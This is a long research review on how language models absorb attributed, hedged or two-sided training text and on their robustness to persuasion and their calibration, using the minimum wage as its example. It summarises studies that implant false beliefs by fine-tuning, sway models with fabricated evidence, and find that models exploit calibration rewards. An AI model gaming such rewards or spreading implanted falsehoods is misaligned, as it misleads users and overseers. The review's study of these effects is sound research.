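Models can learn to trust a source more when the rest of the training data shows that it is reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced famous people's names with random strings and added definitions saying whom each string stood for. One tag marked definitions that agreed with answers elsewhere in the data, and a second tag marked those that didn't. When the researchers later trained the model on new definitions, it absorbed more from those with the first tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. *Taken out of context* (2023) similarly found that models learned to follow the more reliable of two named news sources.

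Where a text names its source also matters. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, each opening with "According to" and a newspaper's name. The models came to prefer newspapers whose claims matched more of the other text, and had almost no preference when support was equal. When the newspaper's name came at the end, the models' internal representations no longer separated the better-supported newspapers from the rest. These models process text from left to right, so a source named after a claim can't affect how they process the claim.

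Naming the source first isn't enough, though, since Mayne and colleagues also put warnings at the start. The results probably differed because tracking the source helped models predict other text in the earlier experiments, whereas nothing else in the *Negation Neglect* documents depended on the warning. For a contested claim, a developer would have to decide which sources the other text should confirm, which is close to choosing a side.

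If the attribution disappears, the model is left with two conflicting claims. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained models on pairs of conflicting facts and found that the models gave both facts nearly equal probability. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the probabilities were 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.66 for a fact with no conflicting version. Such a model might give users opposite verdicts on the minimum wage, like the argument-first model described earlier.

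Models can retain hedges from their training text when the hedges are attached to individual claims. *It's All Training* (2026) used reasoning text that marked particular claims as confident or uncertain. Three of the four models trained on it answered less accurately when uncertain markers dominated their reasoning, so the markers were informative about accuracy. These models wrote the markers themselves before answering, whereas Mayne and colleagues' models answered without the warning in their context.

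### The minimum-wage example

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Some economists argue that a large rise in the minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment, because some jobs then cost more than they bring in; others reply that employers with wage-setting power may hire more." Nobody has tested what a model learns from such sentences, so what follows is inference from the experiments above.

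The attribution "some economists argue that" is inside the sentence, as "not" was in the successful documents. But "not" changes the words the model has to predict, while the attribution leaves the claim intact. After "a large rise in the minimum wage", the model still learns to predict "reduces low-skilled employment", as it would from a bare conclusion. The model might therefore learn the attribution, as it did with local negations, or learn the claim without it, as it did with warnings.

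If a model learned both sides' claims as plain facts, this would probably do less harm to the reasons than to the verdicts. The verdicts "employment falls" and "employment may rise" conflict, but it can be true both that some jobs would cost more than they bring in and that some employers hold down wages. The model could still use both reasons together, which is a possible advantage of two-sided arguments over a balanced set of bare conclusions.

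Developers could also choose wording that makes the dispute harder to lose:

| Wording | What a model may learn |
|---|---|
| "Economists dispute the following", then a page arguing that a large rise destroys jobs | That a large rise destroys jobs |
| "Some economists argue that a large rise reduces low-skilled employment; others reply that it may not" | Either the disagreement or two conflicting claims |
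| "Estimates of the effect on low-skilled employment range from a clear fall to almost none" | That estimates differ |
| "A large rise reduces low-skilled employment where employers compete for workers, but may not where one employer dominates" | A conditional claim |

The third wording never states either verdict as a separate claim, so there is less to detach from its context. The fourth makes the hedge part of the claim, but it also takes a position on why the evidence conflicts.

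Small choices of wording can mislead a model even when the numbers are right. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Misleading wording about arrests led models to assert that people had been arrested for arson, even when the posts gave the correct count of 24. A document could report Dube's estimate accurately and still teach a model that the rise causes job losses if it described the rise as "job-killing".

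Negation inside the sentence may also be less reliable in a model that has had only pretraining. *Represented but misread* (2026) found two such models that almost always answered "False" to negated statements about which country a city is in. Their general internal signal for truth tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the answers.

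### Training for balance

Other researchers train models to give balanced answers directly. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave a model matching requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They used reinforcement learning, with another language model judging both how evenly the answers framed the subjects and how helpful they were. On the prompts for even framing, the reward was a product:

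> reward = balance score × helpfulness score

A vague answer that only lists both sides therefore gets little reward, even if it is balanced. Without the second term, the model would learn to hedge or refuse. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised Qwen3-14B's score for even framing from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. In a separate test, the trained model also valued the lives of different racial and political groups more equally, so the training changed more than its tone.

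Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded answers for covering a reference list of perspectives without repeating any. Each perspective had a name attached, so attribution was part of the format. This training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average coverage score to 46.7, compared with 27.2 for the untrained model when instructed to include several views. But a model that covers every view on the minimum wage could still favour one of them when writing a staffing plan.

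Both methods reward a model's own answers, so they don't test what it learns from reading two-sided text. Training on Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers comes closer to that test, and it moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that models' political stances correlate strongly with the stances in their training data, but left the effect of changing that data to future work.

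### Describing a dispute and taking a side

A model that describes a dispute fairly may still lean toward one side. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Given the words "Medicare for All would", the earlier version continued with "be a disaster", while the assistant described the policy neutrally. Tam still found a direction in the assistant's internal activity that separated Republican from Democratic tweets. In earlier work, pushing the activity along that direction had produced partisan text. She concludes that the training hid the partisan structure but left it intact.

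The evidence does not establish that conclusion. A model has to distinguish Republican arguments from Democratic ones to describe a dispute, so the direction may represent knowledge of the two sides without a preference for either.

Pradhan and Fore (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, provide better evidence of hidden positions. They studied the advice models gave on 220 contested questions. One model followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, yet a probe of its internal activity could identify the side the model itself takes with 88 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 percent. Shifting this activity toward the opposite side reversed the advice in two of three open-weight models.

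Experiments on two-sided text should therefore measure how well a model describes each side separately from which position it takes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) has a useful design for this. It trains a model towards one side of a cultural value, then measures both its default answers and its ability to take the opposite side on request. For the minimum wage, a researcher could ask a model to explain each side's case, then ask for its own forecast without mentioning economists or a dispute.

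The test should also include decisions, because a model's stated answers can be a poor guide to what it chooses. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, models trained on false facts gave the false answer to at least 95.8 percent of direct questions. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the choice that fit the false facts only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true facts.

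## Robustness to counterargument

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that someone with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as well as someone who knows the way, but that true opinions tend to run away until a person ties them down by working out why they are true. John Stuart Mill similarly warned in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that beliefs without conviction behind them give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument". If language models are similar, a model trained on arguments should keep its verdict under challenge better than one trained on bare conclusions.

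In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire and his colleagues tested a version of this idea on people. They used truisms that students had rarely heard anyone question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students worked through arguments supporting a truism, while others worked through objections to it and refutations of those objections. Everyone then read an attack on the truism. The supporting arguments alone did little to protect students' belief in the truism, while the refutations protected it much more, even when the attack used objections the students had not seen refuted.

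So the kind of argument may matter as well as whether one is given. But McGuire chose truisms because people have had no practice in defending them, whereas people do have practice in defending claims about the minimum wage. He also counted it as a success when students didn't change their minds, though refusing to change one's mind on a contested claim can be a mistake.

### Stubbornness and responsiveness

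A robustness test should include both strong and weak objections and compare how far each kind moves the model. If the test only counts how often a model keeps its verdict, a model that answers "yes" to the minimum-wage question regardless of the objection would get a perfect score.

Evaluators can test whether a model weighs objections without knowing whether the contested claim is true. People who disagree about minimum wages can usually agree that a study of 5,000 restaurants is stronger evidence than a study of five, or that "I don't think so" is no evidence at all. A model that shifts its position equally in response to strong and weak objections is not weighing them, whatever conclusion it reaches.

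### Content and weight of a belief

Two models can make the same forecast and still react differently to the same objection. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate a belief's *content*, which is what the model predicts now, from its *weight*, which is how many new observations that prediction is worth. (This weight has nothing to do with the weights inside the network.)

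Their example is a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. An observer who at first considers every chance equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss this probability of heads:

> p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives 2/4 and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so both predictions are 0.5. After one more head, the first rises to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second to 22/43, or about 0.51.

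The same arithmetic roughly shows how firmly someone should hold a view about the minimum wage. Neumark counted 28 of 33 credible studies as pointing to job losses. If we treat each study as a toss, the probability that the next one will agree is 29/35, or 0.83. Someone who has read only four studies, all of them finding job losses, gets almost the same figure (5/6). One contrary study lowers the forecast to 0.81 for someone who knows all 33 studies and to 0.71 for someone who has read only four. Real studies share data and differ in quality, so 33 of them provide less evidence than 33 independent tosses, but the person who has read four should still change their forecast more.

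To measure weight, Li and colleagues set up a belief in a model, add m new tosses and see how far the final prediction follows the old evidence (a) and the new evidence (S):

> w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer, w equals the number of tosses the belief is based on. If the old evidence counts four times as much as 16 new tosses, w is 64.

Li and colleagues tested nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented the same evidence either as a record of every toss or as a summary that gave only the counts. An ideal observer would treat the two alike. In the models, 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The researchers also chose records and summaries that led to nearly identical estimates, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of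 six models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In a fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary.

In another condition, which resembled a bare conclusion, the prompt reported a source's estimate of the probability of heads without any tosses. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Llama 3.1 8B did not change its answer after sixteen new tosses. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, it weighted the source's estimate as heavily as 54 tosses. A model's answer after a bare statement can therefore seem either fixed or just slow to change, depending on how the tester words the question.

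The researchers also set beliefs by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activity. In two 8-billion-parameter models, steering produced the same predictions as a real record. But after sixteen new tosses, at most 12 percent of the effect remained in one model and 24 percent in the other, compared with 42 and 43 percent for real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered belief in place, so the loss came from the new evidence. A third model kept 40 percent of the steered belief but only 29 percent of the belief set by a real record.

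Li and colleagues suggest that these models work out the weight of the evidence behind an answer each time from the text they are given, rather than keeping a count of it. When some of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. When these models miscounted, their answers still followed the written count.

All of these beliefs came from the prompt or from the activations, so the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning would do. Li and colleagues propose fine-tuning two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then showing both the same contrary evidence. That is close to comparing argument training with bare-conclusion training. If their explanation also holds for fine-tuned beliefs, a model that answers directly would have no evidence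 to re-read, however it was trained. A model that writes its argument first could re-read that argument, and its verdict might be firmer for that reason alone, even if the argument was poor.

### What implanted beliefs withstand

*Believe It or Not* tested false claims implanted by fine-tuning in a four-turn debate, in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and tried to convince the model that the claim was false. In a self-scrutiny test, the model was told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, it was asked to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim was true.

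Document-trained models withstood such pressure much better than prompted ones, though less well on the most egregious falsehoods. One document-trained model had learned that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, though they actually rejected it. After the warning about its fine-tuning, the model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52 percent to 48.

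The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason for longer in several ways, up to about 1,200 tokens, but none consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. The model switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. When confronted with well-known facts that contradicted a claim, models often replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding and continued to accept both the facts and the claim.

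The models' replies in the debates suggest that arguments might help a belief survive by giving the model supporting details to cite. The document-trained models often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented world in their training documents. A model trained only to say "yes" would have had no such details, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

The models held to false claims against an opponent who had the better case, so their firmness doesn't show good reasoning. In a few instances, a model's firmness also depended on the task. For example, the model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

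Detailed evidence changed these models' beliefs much more than argument did. In one test, the model appeared to run a web search that returned a full account of the truth, and its belief in the false claim dropped substantially. But a search that returned a full account of the false version similarly moved the original model, which started with the correct belief, toward the false claim. The models apparently responded to detailed text from a source that looked authoritative, whether or not it was true. A web page summarizing Dube's study might therefore change a model's forecast for California more than four turns of argument from a user would.

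*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that a model designed to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt held on to those facts under push-back less often than models trained on 10,000 documents about one fact. It still held on to them more often than the original model, Qwen3-8B, did. The researchers had trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and then tested it with new facts. In the push-back test, a user first told the model that its answer contradicted reliable sources, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite.

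This test measures resistance to pressure without evidence, because the user never quoted a source. Another test asked questions that presupposed the truth. In one example, the tag contained the false claim that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978, and the question mentioned business records of a 1975 office in Albuquerque. A Llama model trained in the same way replied that Albuquerque was an early place of operation, not the founding site. The tag contained only the bare claim, so the model made up this defence itself. A model trained on bare conclusions may be able to do the same, which would reduce the advantage of having learned an argument.

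### Training a model when to yield

Developers can also train models directly to respond to persuasion in the right way. In an early attempt, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two language models discuss trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn, so that every conversation branched into a tree. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer higher-scoring replies.

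One version was trained only on cases where the model should have resisted, another only on cases where it should have yielded, and a third on an equal mix of the two. In half of the test conversations, the model started with the right answer and had to keep it, and in the other half it started with a wrong answer and had to accept a correction. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for Llama 3.1 70B.

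| Training | Should resist | Should yield | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Yielding only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

After resistance training, the model almost stopped accepting corrections. The training also failed to improve its average score on the first half of the test, partly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. A developer who looked only at a separate test of resistance to misinformation would still have chosen resistance training over balanced training, even though it produced the worse model. On that test, resistance training cut the rate at which models adopted false answers from 60.8 to 15.1 percent, while balanced training cut it to 22.7 percent.

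Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also investigated how a model with balanced training decides whether to switch answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted with 96 percent accuracy whether it would switch. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. So the model had learned to switch when it rated the other answer as more plausible, which works well for trivia because plausible answers are more often correct.

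That rule would be much less useful for the minimum wage. A model that already leaned towards the view that minimum wages cause job losses would readily accept arguments for that view and resist arguments against it, however good they were. The scoring also requires correct answers, so a developer who used a chosen verdict instead would be training the model to yield to one side.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, trained models only to resist persuasion. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a statement was hateful, then tried to talk them out of correct answers over up to four turns. They collected conversations in which a model had given in and fine-tuned each model on 400 examples to identify the rhetorical tactic and keep its answer. As a simpler alternative, they prompted the original models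 to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows robustness, the percentage of cases in which persuasion did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Model | No intervention | Instruction in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
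| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning worked very well on GPT-4o-mini and barely at all on the Llama models, which did better with the instruction. The reason isn't clear, but the training method may explain some of the difference. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others by adjusting a small set of added weights. The instruction alone gave GPT-4o-mini most of the improvement that fine-tuning did, which suggests that the model could already recognize persuasion but did not resist it by default.

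Huang and colleagues used arguments only for wrong answers, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on their measure. The results of the 2024 study are good reason to worry about this. A model trained to name the tactic behind every objection might dismiss Dube's study as an appeal to authority.

### Arguments and evidence in the prompt

In other experiments, researchers change only what a model reads before it answers. These can't show how well a verdict learned in training would withstand counterarguments, but they show which kinds models respond to.

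In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles. GPT-4.1 then made up evidence for each claim, with one copy of the model drafting, another looking for flaws and a third rewriting. Seven systems rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The made-up evidence raised ratings by 93 percent on average. For the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

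With the first drafts as evidence, GPT-5's rating for the same claims fell slightly, to 1.72. After one round of criticism and rewriting, the revised drafts raised it to 3.57. So GPT-5 did distinguish between weak and strong-looking evidence, which is part of good reasoning. It couldn't tell that the better evidence was also made up, but experts didn't do well at that either. They gave the evidence an average credibility score of 3.79 out of 5 and judged 89.5 percent of it credible. It is reasonable to believe a credible report more than a bare claim when there is no way to check the source.

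After reading the evidence, GPT-5 changed its advice in 29 percent of 800 cases, often from cautious to potentially harmful. Reasoning did not help. One Qwen model gave the subtlest claims an average score of 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without it. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model more likely to build on the premises it is given instead of checking them against its existing knowledge.

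The effect shrank when another model described the intention behind the evidence and that description was placed first, as a warning. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, GPT-5's rating for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. For a contested claim, such warnings could also discredit honest arguments, because someone who cites a real study of job losses also intends to support a conclusion.

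*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) comes closest of these experiments to a real dispute. It covers 30 controversial historical, political and religious questions. For each question, the prompt contained three to seven one-sentence arguments, all for the same side. Five models each answered every question 50 times, and a model's most common answer counted as its position.

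Llama 3.3 70B sided with the arguments on 10 percent of the questions before reading them and on 43 percent afterwards. Presentation mattered a good deal for some models. gpt-oss-120b went from 13 to 60 percent when the arguments were in a single paragraph, but reached only 17 percent when the prompt presented them as a conversation in which it had already agreed to each one. Across all the models and settings, most positions that began as neutral or opposed stayed that way. There was no clear trend with the number of arguments.

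When Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from other questions, fewer positions changed. He concludes that the content of the arguments matters more than sycophancy. The experiment gives good evidence that content matters, but not for the comparison with sycophancy. Arguments about another question also conceal which side the user is on, so a model that simply agreed with the user would have stopped changing its position too. A better control would state the user's position without any arguments. This would also directly compare a bare conclusion with an argument, though in the prompt rather than in training.

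### Harder to move, or easier to attack

An argument gives a model something to say in its defence, and it also gives a critic something to attack. A small calculation shows how the second effect could work. Suppose a model's belief in a claim C depends on a premise R:

> P(C) = P(C | R) P(R) + P(C | not R) P(not R)

Let C be the claim that a large rise in the minimum wage will reduce low-skilled employment in a particular town, and R the claim that employers there will cut more jobs than they add. Suppose the model gives R a probability of 0.9, and gives C a probability of 0.9 if R is true and 0.3 if R is false. Its confidence in C is then 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84. A critic points out that one hospital employs most of the town's low-paid workers and has been holding down both wages and hiring. If this lowers the probability of R to 0.2, confidence in C falls to 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, and the model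 should change its forecast.

A model trained on the bare conclusion could also start at 0.84. If it has learned no connection between the verdict and the premise, the critic's point would leave it at 0.84. It would look more robust, but only because it did not connect a good objection to the verdict. But pretraining has probably taught it some connection, so the two models would differ less than in this example.

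The structure of the argument also affects robustness. The labour-cost argument depends on all of its premises, so a critic has to defeat only one. If the training data gave several independent reasons, such as labour costs and the results of separate studies, the verdict could survive the loss of any one of them.

All this assumes that the model's verdict depends on its reasons, which the results with scrambled rationales make doubtful. If the verdict doesn't depend on them, the model might concede the critic's point about the hospital and still repeat its forecast. Or it might defend the verdict with fluent arguments unrelated to why it gave the verdict, which would make mistakes harder for users to notice.

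Argument training probably makes a model harder to talk out of its verdict, because the model can cite supporting details in reply. There is much less reason to think it helps the model tell good objections from bad ones. Neither kind of training is likely to protect a verdict from a detailed, credible-looking document in the prompt, since such a document weakened even beliefs built on 40,000 documents full of supporting reasons. These are inferences, because nobody seems to have trained matched models on verdicts and on arguments for a contested claim and then challenged both with the same objections.

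McGuire's work suggests adding an arm to that experiment in which the records state an objection and refute it. A second set of records, equally long, would contain only supporting arguments. If models resemble McGuire's students, the refutations should protect the verdict better than the supporting arguments do, even against new objections. But a model may learn the objection without the refutation, as models in *Negation Neglect* learned false claims without the warnings around them. The refutation would probably need to be in the same sentence as the objection.

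The test itself could use objections like these against a model trained on the labour-cost argument:

| Objection | Response of a good reasoner |
|---|---|
| "I don't think so. Are you sure?" | Keeps its forecast |
| "My sister runs a café and didn't sack anyone after the last rise." | Barely changes it |
| "One hospital employs most low-paid workers here and holds down their wages." | Lowers its forecast for this town, but not for a city with many employers |
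| "A study of 5,000 restaurants found no fall in employment after a similar rise." | Lowers its forecast more than it would for a study of five restaurants |

Models trained on the opposite verdict should face equally strong objections. Before the test, the experimenter would match the models' initial forecasts so that the models differed as little as possible in content. The experimenter could then estimate weight by adding summaries of contrary studies one at a time and counting how many it takes to lower each model's forecast from 0.8 to 0.5.

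## Calibration when there is no answer key

Suppose two models both give an 80 percent chance that a large minimum-wage rise reduces low-skilled employment. Their responses to objections show how resistant that figure is to change (the weight of the belief), but not whether it was reasonable. When questions have known answers, researchers can check this by counting, because a well-calibrated model is right on about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence. To find out whether training on arguments or on bare conclusions makes a model overconfident about a contested claim, a developer needs a substitute for that count.

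### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

> ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

N is the total number of answers, and |Bₘ| is the number in bin m. acc(Bₘ) is the share of answers in that bin that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

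If a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and 60 are right, its calibration error is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. If it also gives 100 answers at 50 percent confidence and 50 are right, the error for that group is 0, so the average error over all 200 answers is 0.15.

A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure how reliably a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

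### Eighteen tasks with and without rationales

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how training on rationales affects accuracy and calibration. Their 18 tasks included mathematics, common sense, sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained one copy of LLaMA-2-7B on answers alone and another on rationales followed by answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales without seeing the answers, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer.

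Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks, although they raised it by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics tasks. The researchers examined 100 questions that only the model trained on bare answers got right. The other model's rationale was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18 and just restated the question in 23. On three tasks, the researchers replaced the rationales with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the answer-only level, so the content of the rationales had caused the drop.

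Calibration improved more often than accuracy did. Fine-tuning on bare answers tends to make a model overconfident, and adding rationales reduced this effect on 12 of the 18 tasks. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) for the five tasks where calibration improved most, four in mathematics and one in science.

| LLaMA-2-7B | Answers alone | Rationales and answers |
|---|---|---|
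| Before fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.059 |

These are the most favourable tasks, so the typical benefit was much smaller. Gains in calibration also closely tracked gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.968 across the 18 tasks. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 50.9 points and ECE fell by 54.4. Given those figures, average confidence can have fallen by at most 11 points. The model became better calibrated mainly by getting more answers right, which isn't possible on a claim with no agreed answer.

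A smaller part of the benefit might carry over. On the line Zhu and colleagues fitted to their results, a task with no change in accuracy would still show an ECE improvement of about 0.05. They suggest that training on bare answers keeps raising the model's confidence even after it gets the answer right, because the loss continues to fall as the probability approaches 1. A rationale gives the model other text to learn from. This explanation doesn't depend on the answers being true, so it could apply to a model trained thousands of times to say "yes" about the minimum wage. But it is a hypothesis that Zhu and colleagues didn't test directly.

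The effects had the same direction in other models and training settings, but their size was less stable. A search for better settings reduced the ECE improvement on GSM8K from 0.544 to 0.394.

### Confidence measured by votes

Zhu and colleagues measured confidence by sampling ten answers to each question. They took the most common answer as the model's final answer, and its share of the ten as the model's confidence. The method is reasonable, but it can distort the comparison in several ways.

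With only ten samples, chance inflates the share of the most common answer. A model split evenly between "yes" and "no" would get an average confidence of about 62 percent, because one answer usually leads by luck. The sampling also used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words come up more often than the model's own probabilities imply. For example, a one-word answer with a probability of 90 percent would come up about 94 percent of the time.

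Votes also measure a confidence that users can't see in any single answer. The argument-first model described earlier, which answers "yes" to 60 percent of users, would get a confidence of about 60 percent, which may be sensible for the minimum wage.

A different measure of confidence might have given a less favourable result. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made the probabilities of the answer's tokens worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even when it improved accuracy. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable and often improved. Welch and colleagues explain that the answer is usually settled during the reasoning, before the model writes it, so its probability mostly reflects whether it fits the reasoning.

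For a contested claim, even the votes might be uninformative. In the 18 tasks, different questions had different answers, and a model could reason to the wrong one. If every training record supports the claim that a large minimum-wage rise reduces employment, all ten samples will probably support it too. The model would then show 100 percent confidence whether it had learned from arguments or bare conclusions.

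### Reasoning models and rewards for calibration

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and many newer models reason at length before they answer. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a larger model's correct solutions to mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model's confidence before it began to reason predicted which problems it would solve less well than the original model's did (0.526 against 0.594, where 0.5 is chance). Voting among all its solutions gave 59.8 percent accuracy, but voting among only the most confident tenth gave 54.4 percent. Confidence during the reasoning was more useful. Abandoning solutions when confidence dropped raised accuracy on one competition from 18.8 to 26.9 percent. Li and colleagues didn't train a version on answers alone, so their results don't conflict with the earlier study, but they show that learning from good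 reasoning isn't enough to make a model's confidence reliable.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can worsen calibration by raising confidence without a matching rise in accuracy, at least in small models on questions designed to trap them.

Developers can reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q with each answer and trained it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

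> reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90 percent loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10 percent loses 0.01. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

The experiment also separated the effect of this reward from the effect of writing about doubt. The table gives ECE on questions that require combining several passages, after the researchers removed some of those passages.

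| Reward during training | Without written analysis of doubt | With written analysis of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Correctness and confidence | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Written analysis helped a little, and the reward helped far more. On six other datasets, the full method reduced ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high. But in the experiments of *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), the full method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on both accuracy and calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited some rewards of this general kind on practical datasets.

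Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to state its confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes confidence targets from a model's own sampled answers and avoids training it to imitate incorrect reasoning. Using this method to prepare models for reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

These methods rely on an answer key. If a developer entered "yes" as the right answer to the minimum wage question, c would equal 1 whenever the model said "yes". The model would then earn the most reward by reporting 100 percent confidence, so it would learn to be overconfident, which the reward was designed to prevent.

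### What the confidence refers to

Before looking for a substitute for an answer key, a tester has to know which claim a model's confidence refers to. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that ECE makes sense only if confidence and correctness concern the same proposition. It told fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no substantive answer. Compliance ranged from 6.9 to 79.6 percent of such cases, and some models instead gave figures such as 0.95, apparently to express confidence in declining to answer. If a model says "economists disagree, and I am 95 percent sure," the figure may likewise refer to the disagreement and not to employment.

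The question also has to be specific. "Will fewer low-skilled people have jobs two years after the rise?" could mean fewer than before the rise or fewer than there would have been without it. A recession could make the first true and the second false.

### Questions that are later resolved

One substitute for an answer key is to ask a model for forecasts that can be checked later. The tester could ask for the probability that official fast-food employment in California will be lower next year than this year, then ask the same question for hundreds of combinations of state, industry and year. Once the figures came out, the tester could calculate expected calibration error (ECE) and compare a model trained on arguments with one trained on bare conclusions.

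This test is weak because the questions that resolve are usually not the ones in dispute. Economists can look up how many people California's restaurants employ, but Dube still disagrees with Clemens and colleagues about how many they would have employed without the $20 minimum wage. A model could forecast employment well from population growth and the business cycle while being badly overconfident about the minimum wage's effect. A better test would use forecasts that depend heavily on the disputed effect, such as the difference in employment growth between neighbouring counties when only one raises its minimum wage, though other local differences would still affect the outcome.

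### The spread of expert opinion

A tester could instead compare a model's confidence with expert opinion. Using the majority view as the right answer is a mistake, because it treats a 51–49 split like a unanimous verdict. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* and propose comparing a model's probabilities with the full distribution of human judgements.

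Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that majority labels can give a misleading measure of calibration. In an artificial example, 70 percent of annotators would give certain items one label and 30 percent another. A standard method of correcting confidence, fitted to the majority labels, made the model more certain about these disputed items. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percent when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26 to 9.64 percent when measured against the spread of labels.

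Disagreement among annotators can also make a suitably cautious model look poorly calibrated. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested models that score educational assessments. Claude Haiku's expected calibration error was 0.051 when the human annotators agreed and 0.209 when they split two to one, but some of its doubt in the split cases was probably justified.

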